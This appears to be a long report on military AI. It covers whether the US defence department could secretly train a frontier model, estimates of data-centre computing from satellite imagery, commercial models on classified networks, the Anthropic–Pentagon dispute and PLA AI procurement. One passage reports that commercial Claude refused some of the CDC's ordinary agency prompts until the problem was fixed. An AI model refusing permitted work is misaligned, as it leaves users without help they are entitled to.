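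The department also wants more AI data centres on its land. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease sites on five bases. The companies would build and own the computers, so a large data centre on an air base may be unrelated to DoD's own research.

| Machine | Who runs it | H100 equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | Operating |
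| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | Operating |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | Operating |
| Solstice | Argonne | 400,000–900,000 | Planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | About 25,000 | Accounts conflict |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Not announced | Due 2027 and 2028 |
| Narwhal | US Navy | About 14 | Announced 2020 |

The range for Solstice is wide because a Rubin chip has a much bigger advantage over an H100 in eight-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, than in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training. Advertised speeds can mislead even more. Buck put Solstice at 5,000 exaflops, or 50 quadrillion operations a second for each chip, but that figure is for four-bit arithmetic, which is even less precise. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin chip performs about 4 quadrillion operations a second, less than a tenth as many.

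### The Genesis Mission

The government's most ambitious public plan for AI computing is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The mission connects the computers and data of the department's laboratories, pays for research on a list of national problems, and trains scientists to use AI.

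By its first anniversary the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project will use AI to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Another covers the design, licensing and operation of nuclear power plants. Most of this work is civilian, but Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the list of problems also includes speeding up the design of weapons systems.

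Burt also reported that the White House promised more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added AI tools and computing credits. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) valued these at $2.4 billion. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt its servers draw. Even if the government spent all $5 billion on computers, at that price it would buy about 115 megawatts, roughly an eighth of Colossus 2.

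Some of the money may also have come from other research, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The laboratories used to work with manufacturers on record-breaking machines that the government then owned, but now they increasingly share or rent such machines. An Oak Ridge official said at an event that the laboratory leases Lux and supplies the space, power and cooling, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at the same event that the government was "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

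This is good evidence that the department does not expect to outbuild the AI companies. It is weaker evidence about DoD, which has a separate budget and different reasons for secrecy. But if DoD were building its own enormous computer, it would be doing so while the department, which has the most experience with such machines, was turning to industry for them.

### Estimating a data centre's computing power

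Epoch finds most sites through news reports, permits and company announcements. Its analysts then study satellite and aerial photographs, focusing on the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling gives a rough idea of the site's power use.

The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the space the units take up. A model uses these measurements to estimate how much power the whole site can use. Dividing by about 1.3 to remove overheads gives the power available to the computers. The analysts then use what they know about the chips to estimate how much computing that power supports. Permits, such as those for gas turbines, provide a check.

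Suppose a site's cooling equipment suggests that it can use 130 megawatts, which would leave about 100 megawatts for the computers. Colossus 2 draws about 850 watts for each H100 equivalent, so a site with similar chips would have about 118,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity can be from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on fan speed, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The site could therefore have between 59,000 and 235,000 H100 equivalents.

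The method can also miss sites. Epoch says that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. When Epoch launched its public database in November 2025, the 13 sites covered had about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Coverage has grown since then, but the launch figures show that even a careful public survey can leave out most of the world's computing power.

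Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is hard to tell from photographs of a site how many chips it has, which type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the chips are not visible, but argues that images can support broad estimates of capacity and expose misleading company announcements. Its author, who had worked on Epoch's project, concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because they are easier to recognise.

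Even a good estimate of a site's size does not show who is using it or for what. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms are sometimes secret. The NSA's data centre at Bluffdale, Utah, was built in the early 2010s with a power supply of about 65 megawatts. Its location and approximate size are public, but what its computers do is not.

### How many chips one model needs

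Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) 16-bit operations a second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. A run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

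An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server and network power roughly doubles that. The 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, or about 52 with cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and at the efficiency of Colossus 2 the same run would need about 25 megawatts before overheads.

A separate figure supports this lower estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described Solstice, in its original Blackwell version, as a 200-megawatt system with 100,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the roughly 11,600 Blackwells needed for the run would draw about 23 megawatts.

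Here is how the requirements change with the size of the run, using the H100 figures without overheads:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the computers | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 8,700 | 12 megawatts | 19 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 2.6 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 87,000 | 120 megawatts | 8 days |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 434,000 | 600 megawatts | 39 days |

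The last column optimistically assumes that Colossus 2 could work on a single model with no loss of efficiency. Even so, a run of 10²⁶ operations is now a small job for a leading company. Equinox could do it in just under four months, but only by using the whole machine. Argonne intends Equinox for thousands of researchers, so a secret run would be difficult to explain to those waiting to use it.

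On any of these assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use less power than the 100 megawatts in Epoch's warning. A run three times as large would use more than that with H100s, though probably not with newer chips. The claim that the computers for a secret frontier model would certainly be visible therefore depends on how many operations such a model needs.

### What Anthropic disclosed

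Outsiders used to answer that question with their own estimates. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released similar data and proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue.

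Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. Many "used considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, the later, computing-intensive stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code.

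The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, pointed out in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He had guessed that the company trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, but lowered his estimate to about 25,000 after the disclosure. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than his guesses, but they do not include a number for each model.

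Nesov also considered the possibility that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. He thinks training methods developed since then make each operation about three times as productive. If so, a developer using the new methods could produce a model as good as Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic has already released Fable 5.2, and matching that model would take more.

### The case that a secret model is possible

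Kaplan's disclosure removes the easiest objection to a secret model, that it would need too much computing power to hide. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train one, a government would need about 29,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the 15 million H100 equivalents delivered by late 2025. No public count of chips is accurate enough to show that many missing. Epoch could also overlook a site that small, and the NSA already has a data centre with more power than such a site would need.

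The government could also afford the servers. At Epoch's figure of $44 billion a gigawatt, 40 megawatts would cost about $1.8 billion, including the building. That is about a ninth of the unexplained $16.4 billion increase in DoD's military intelligence request for 2027.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion mainly worried about international agreements to limit AI, which would rely on monitoring large computers. One of them concluded that covert projects would be easier than a prominent proposal for such an agreement assumed. The same reasoning applies to a secret DoD project, but none of them offered evidence that one exists.

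A company could also train a secret model for a government customer on publicly known machines, rather than on a government computer. Satellite evidence could do almost nothing to confirm or rule this out, since the data centre would look the same whichever model was inside. DoD would then have access to a secret frontier model without being able to make one itself, and some of the company's staff would know about the model.

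### The case against

Before the final training run, developers train many smaller models to find out which methods and data work, and some of their large runs fail. If, for illustration, this work took nine times as much computing as the final run, the whole project would last about 1,000 days on 29,000 H100s. Finishing in a year would take about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts, and Epoch usually notices projects of that size.

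The companies can run far more experiments. Anthropic's Indiana site alone could handle about 28 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, if Anthropic used it for nothing else. Much of the capacity goes to customers, but the rest still gives the company many more chances to find a better method.

The disclosure makes a secret computer more plausible, but it also makes know-how a bigger obstacle than the chips. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, more than larger computers, account for most of the recent growth in capability. If outsiders overestimated the computing power behind Claude, they must have underestimated how much Anthropic had learned about using it. A government team with the same 29,000 chips would have to make those discoveries itself or get them from a company, which makes it harder to believe that a secret team could use the chips well.

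Such a team would need experienced people, most of whom work for the AI companies, and their absence might be noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar silence would be harder to detect today because AI companies publish so little of their best work. But researchers at these companies know each other and often change jobs, so they would probably notice and talk about it if a few dozen of the best moved to secret government work.

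The standard a secret government model would have to beat also keeps rising. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure, describes measurements that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. To be ahead, a secret government model would have to beat the November model, which scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model on sale. To stay ahead, a government would have to repeat its success every few months, with more chips, money and people each time. A site as large as Anthropic's in Indiana would cost about $46 billion, almost as much as DoD's entire military intelligence request for 2027.

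DoD's reliance on Claude for classified work, its hurry to replace Claude with other companies' models, and the NSA's use of company models all suggest that the department has no better model in secret. If it had one, it would have had less reason to buy the others. The evidence is not conclusive, because the officials who buy commercial models might not know about a secret one, though a model too secret for them to use would also be less useful to the department.

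### Weighing the two sides

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule began with a 5% chance of a secret lead. If a secret model had only a 10% chance of leaving no trace, the absence of any sign would reduce that 5% to about 0.5%. If Kaplan's disclosure raises the chance of leaving no trace to 50%, the result is the 2.6% worked out earlier, which is about five times as high but still low.

If the disclosure also shows that building such a model takes more expertise than people thought, the 5% should change too. Starting from 1% instead, with the same 50% chance of leaving no trace, gives about 0.5% again, because the two effects cancel out. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of the computer alone cannot establish whether a secret model exists.

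The computers needed for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations could go unnoticed, so the need for them does not rule out a secret frontier model. It is much harder to believe that DoD has secretly built a model better than the companies' unreleased ones, and harder still that it has kept such a lead for years. GCHQ kept such a lead in cryptography, but it had no competitors spending billions of dollars on the same problem. A secret version of a company's model, adapted with classified data, needs far fewer resources and is much more likely.

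A secret lead would become more plausible if DoD bought tens of thousands of AI chips without a convincing explanation, if well-known researchers left AI companies together for undisclosed government jobs, or if an official with direct knowledge testified to Congress about a secret frontier model. The strongest evidence would be a result that no company's model could match, such as breaking a cipher that those models had all failed to break.

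The amount of computing that a frontier model needs could also change. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, now put off until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If he is right and competitors need as much, a secret rival would require hundreds of megawatts, and the old argument that its computers would be too visible to hide would regain much of its force. If better methods instead reduce the requirement to 10²⁵ operations, photographs of data centres will be almost useless as evidence. If the companies agree to stop at a common limit, as Pachocki proposed, a secret project would have a fixed level to reach and time to catch up.

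## Commercial AI models on military networks

Most of the general-purpose AI that DoD uses comes from companies that sell much the same models to the public. Military users differ from civilians in how long they wait for a model and what they can do with it once they have it. The wait has ranged from four days, for a new version of a model DoD already had, to nearly four years for ChatGPT.

### Getting a model onto a classified network

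Civilians use AI models over the internet, but classified networks have no connection to it, so someone has to install a copy of the model on secure servers inside them. Claude was one of the few language models installed on these networks before 2026. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir supplied the software platform and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud servers, according to German.

The developer also needs permission to do classified work. DoD's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

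The service itself then needs approval. DoD grades cloud services by the most sensitive data they may hold. Impact Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified data. An official must also authorise each system to operate and accept the remaining security risks. Claude got its own approval for Levels 4 and 5 only in June 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, presumably under its partners' approvals.

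Government users may need a different version of a commercial model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. For national security customers, Anthropic made separate models, called Claude Gov, with looser terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, whereas Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

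Finally, the model needs data, which it usually gets through retrieval. Suppliers convert an agency's files, some of them in unusual classified formats, into a library that software can search by meaning as well as by keyword. Many of these systems delete the question and answer when the session ends.

Poor data can make a good model useless. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

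### Four days, 30 days or nine months

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told CDAO to get the latest models to DoD users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers (Department of War (2026)). He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. He wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

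DoD has beaten the target at least once, if an unnamed official is right. The official said DoD had integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of an August 2026 *New York Times* article. The article does not identify the version or the network. Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, DoD's unclassified chatbot portal, so this was probably an update to a service that had already passed its security checks.

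Adding new suppliers took far longer. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini alone, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a planned date for ChatGPT, but it arrived about eight weeks late, on 31 August, the same day as Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before ChatGPT's release. Both products were approved only for unclassified work, and ChatGPT was to gain some of its features later, Vincent reported.

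| What DoD was waiting for | Time | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of Gemini | 4 days | Commercial release |
| Any new model, under the 2026 target | 30 days | Public release |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Almost 9 months | The portal's launch |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 3 years 9 months | ChatGPT's public debut |
| A Top Secret clearance for Anthropic | 18 months | The start of vetting |

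The ChatGPT figures overstate the gap somewhat, because thousands of DoD teams could already use commercial models through intermediaries such as Ask Sage.

If a company releases a better model every three months, a four-day delay leaves military users with an outdated model about 4% of the time, and a 30-day delay does so a third of the time. With a nine-month delay, they are always three models behind.

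The delay on classified networks is harder to measure. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said DoD still planned to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes. But officials had already said that other companies' models were replacing Claude in classified systems. DoD therefore had commercial models in some classified systems before it could offer them to everyone working on those networks.

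For unclassified work, DoD probably gets updates from an approved supplier days or weeks after civilians do, and anything from a new supplier months after.

### Counting GenAI.mil's users

The most quoted figure for DoD's adoption of AI seems to have the wrong starting point. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million six months later. According to Mazol, in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), 80,000 was the number of people in the whole department who used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, in January 2025. They used what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. If he is right, the 19-fold increase took about 17 months and began before GenAI.mil existed.

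The portal grew quickly at first. It had more than 800,000 users about a month after launch, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Mazol gave the same total on 22 September, so growth had nearly stopped, although more than 40% of DoD's three million people had not yet tried the portal.

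Officials and reporters also count different things. Constantin's 1.5 million were "daily users", whereas Mazol's 1.7 million were people who had ever used the portal. In the same week as Mazol's speech, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's all-time total. These two figures cannot both be right unless one of them is a count of something other than people, such as sign-ins.

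Mazol estimates that about half a million people use the portal almost every day, which is 29% of those who have tried it and 17% of the department. This is his most useful figure because the larger totals partly reflect compliance. Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and learn the system. Some users had also switched from other tools. Ask Sage's founder told German that its new government subscriptions had levelled off since January, just after GenAI.mil opened.

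User counts also don't measure the value of the work. One use that officials have promoted is drafting reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). This may save a lot of staff time, but it is very different from finding targets sooner. The January strategy required CDAO to measure the effect on military missions as well as usage, but DoD's announcements have mostly reported usage. In a May announcement, DoD added that the portal was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples.

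Heavier use could leave some people with less capable models. Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, said in September that DoD lacked the computing capacity to use AI in everything, and wanted models of the right size for each job. A clerk filling in travel forms doesn't need a frontier model, but if capacity stays short, people with harder problems may also have to use a smaller one.

### Training on classified data

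DoD is still using the same models as everyone else. To get one better suited to its purposes, it could train a commercial model further on secret data. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of data from military and intelligence operations as an advantage that no other military can copy. A model trained on this data might, for example, recognise the signs of a missile launch without looking up old reports.

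It is not clear whether DoD has gone beyond discussing such training. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. This does not show that the models were trained on classified material, because a company can teach a model military vocabulary and procedures from unclassified documents.

To keep such a model from revealing secrets to the wrong people, DoD could train a separate copy for each group of people with the same access. But ten secret programmes allow 1,023 combinations of access. Most would match no one's actual access, but even a few dozen models would be expensive to train and test.

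DoD would also have to repeat the training whenever it changed models, which conflicts with its 30-day target. With retrieval, it can replace the model and keep the library. Training on secret data therefore makes most sense for a narrow task that a small, cleared team does repeatedly, and least for a general assistant.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for DoD had always prohibited the two uses at the centre of the dispute, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and DoD asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". DoD officials told *The New York Times* that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions. After months of talks, only the restrictions on those two uses remained.

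Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. He believed such decisions belong to the government. His January strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts.

An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

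On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that if Anthropic refused, DoD would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. On 6 March DoD's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

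DoD had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the president's order that month (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). On 27 August she permanently struck down that designation. She found that DoD had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that DoD had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. DoD remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means (MeriTalk).

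Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, disagreed with the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The Washington appeals court ruled for DoD on 25 September. It applied a broader law, which covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. The court also found that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company openly enforcing its terms.

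DoD struggled to carry out the removal. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it suspended the requirement. A DoD official called the suspension temporary and said the department's own order was absolute. DoD stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about a month after the 180-day deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

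The NSA had an exception to the ban for Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials told *The New York Times* that the agency could use it on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Judge Lin cited the government's continuing talks about Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. But a supervised experiment carries less risk than running a model throughout the department, so the exception doesn't entirely contradict the ban.

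The Washington ruling keeps DoD's exclusion of Anthropic in force. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample to predict from.

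### From one supplier to eight

In May 2026, two months after ordering Claude's removal, DoD announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Its announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The eight companies offer different things, so they are not interchangeable replacements for Claude. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computers, though some of these companies also make models. Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. DoD could therefore have a wide choice of models and still depend on a few companies to run them.

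In June President Trump signed a directive on AI for national security. It calls for agencies to adopt the best models quickly and from several suppliers, and for new high-security computing facilities. It also tells agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the forces depend on. The directive replaced a Biden-era memorandum, which the White House blames for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

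Both Anthropic cases involved a dispute over how much control a supplier has over a model after delivering it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running on a national security system. Anthropic could not see how DoD used the model, so its two restrictions were written promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The Washington majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that DoD "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

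A military that never updates its copy of a commercial model avoids unwelcome changes but falls behind. DoD's target of getting new models within 30 days keeps it up to date, but gives suppliers more chances to change how the model behaves and testers less time to notice the changes. DoD can use the June directive to require approval for each change, but not to make a company build the next model.

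Replacing Claude took about seven months from the removal order. This offers other customers limited reassurance, because Anthropic did not cut DoD off. Amodei had offered to help with a transition, and DoD required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A supplier that went bankrupt or withdrew overnight would leave a much bigger gap. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it does not rely on a single language model, which is probably the cheapest protection available.

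Officials also have not published tests comparing Claude with its replacements on military work. The switch shows that DoD could do without Anthropic, but it does not show whether its analysts got a better or worse tool.

### Early access to stronger models

Mythos is the clearest public case of a government agency using a stronger model than the public could buy. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. In June the company began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. If the NSA had Mythos from April, its lead over ordinary customers lasted about two months. The agency may have kept an advantage in hacking, where the public model's safeguards are most likely to apply.

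This was early access to a company's product, so it gave the NSA no lead over Anthropic itself.

The government may soon get early access to more models. In August, the administration told OpenAI, Anthropic and others that it would review new models to check that they could not help people make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The administration exempted open models, including many Chinese ones. In May, Trump had dropped a draft order that would have required a 90-day review, after advisers argued that the wait would help Chinese competitors.

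If reviewers get each model before its release, some officials will know what it can do before the public does. But testing a model for danger is different from using it to analyse intelligence. A 90-day review would give the armed forces a three-month lead over civilians only if they could use the model in their own work during the review, and most military users would still need a copy on a classified network.

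## Chinese military procurement records

No auditor reports publicly on the PLA's AI as GAO does on DoD's, so most public knowledge of it comes from the notices the PLA publishes when it wants to buy something. Some of these notices are very specific, and CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has based a series of studies on them. The notices are much better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

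### How researchers find AI in the notices

A PLA unit may publish several documents for one purchase, first announcing that it plans to buy something, then requesting proposals, and later naming the winner. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) searched such documents for Chinese terms like "neural network" and "target recognition". They compared each document's title with a longer list of terms and separately asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, whether the purchase met their definition of AI. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided.

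Their definition covers AI software, as well as data collection and hardware that may support AI. Their title search terms include "data", "server", "drone" and "experiment". These match many ordinary purchases, so the result depends heavily on how the language model classifies them. The researchers had reason to search widely, because PLA titles can be as vague as "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". But their totals count purchases that might involve AI, a much larger group than purchases of AI systems.

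To study what the PLA asks for, CSET also uses the language model to translate the documents into English. Researchers then read many of the documents and check the translations against the Chinese originals.

### The first counts

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, the first of these studies, covers 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest. It started with more than 66,000 procurement records. About 21,000 of these were equipment contracts, according to one of the researchers in Breaking Defense (2021), and 343 involved AI. The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

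About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which it called roughly equal to US military spending on AI.

That comparison depends on what counts as AI. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers cited previous estimates that DoD spent $0.8–1.3 billion a year on AI and another $1.7–3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. The Chinese figure is higher than the first US range. If autonomous systems are included, as they were in the search of Chinese contracts, the US total is $2.5–4.8 billion, or up to three times the Chinese figure. Because the Chinese figure is a minimum, it cannot show which country spent more.

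CSET also compared notices of 300 US and 119 Chinese contracts from the same months of 2020, and concluded that the two militaries were giving similar attention to similar uses of AI. It warned that the countries' purchasing systems differ greatly and that the pandemic had disrupted business. Another reason for caution is that the number of Chinese contracts depends heavily on which records are included. CSET's other study of that year had 343, almost three times as many.

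### Civilian suppliers

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. It reverses a policy dating from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. The government wants the PLA to benefit from civilian technology and inefficient arms companies to face more competition. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

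McFaul and colleagues analysed 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 to find out who sells AI to the PLA. The notices listed 1,560 winners, 338 of which had won at least two contracts. The researchers looked up those 338 and found that 243 (72%) were companies that did not declare any state ownership.

| Type of repeat supplier | Number | Value of contracts with a published price | Average contract |
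|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with no declared state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

State-owned companies made up 12% of the repeat suppliers but received 63% of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. Newer companies are also winning contracts, but the older arms groups still get the larger ones.

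A company that does not declare state ownership may still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which makes drones, was founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company that isn't state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. It shows that the policy can produce equipment the PLA uses, but it is little evidence that an ordinary civilian start-up could do the same.

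Public notices probably exaggerate the newcomers' share. The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before. A company that does well may later receive contracts by invitation, which the public never sees. Only state-owned companies have traditionally been allowed to compete for most major weapons contracts.

Small suppliers are also not new, and the US uses them too. In CSET's 2020 data, 60% of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were private. DoD's 300 AI contracts from the same year went to 249 suppliers, most of them small defence companies. Universities won 14% of the Chinese contracts but only 3% of the American ones. McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found.

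The published contracts also add up to much less than the earlier spending estimate. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 gave a price, and these totalled $535.5 million over two years. If the other contracts cost the same on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year, which is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion minimum that CSET had estimated for 2020. The PLA may spend most of its AI money through contracts it does not publish, or the old estimate may have been too high. The notices are not enough to tell which, and some from early 2023 are missing.

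From May to December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 award notices for AI, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although the study gives the rise as 16%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. Extending this trend back to 2020 would be risky because the buyers in the two datasets differ. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that state-owned companies, not PLA units, approved most of the AI purchases in the 2020 data, while the buyer in the later data was usually the PLA.

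### What the PLA asks for

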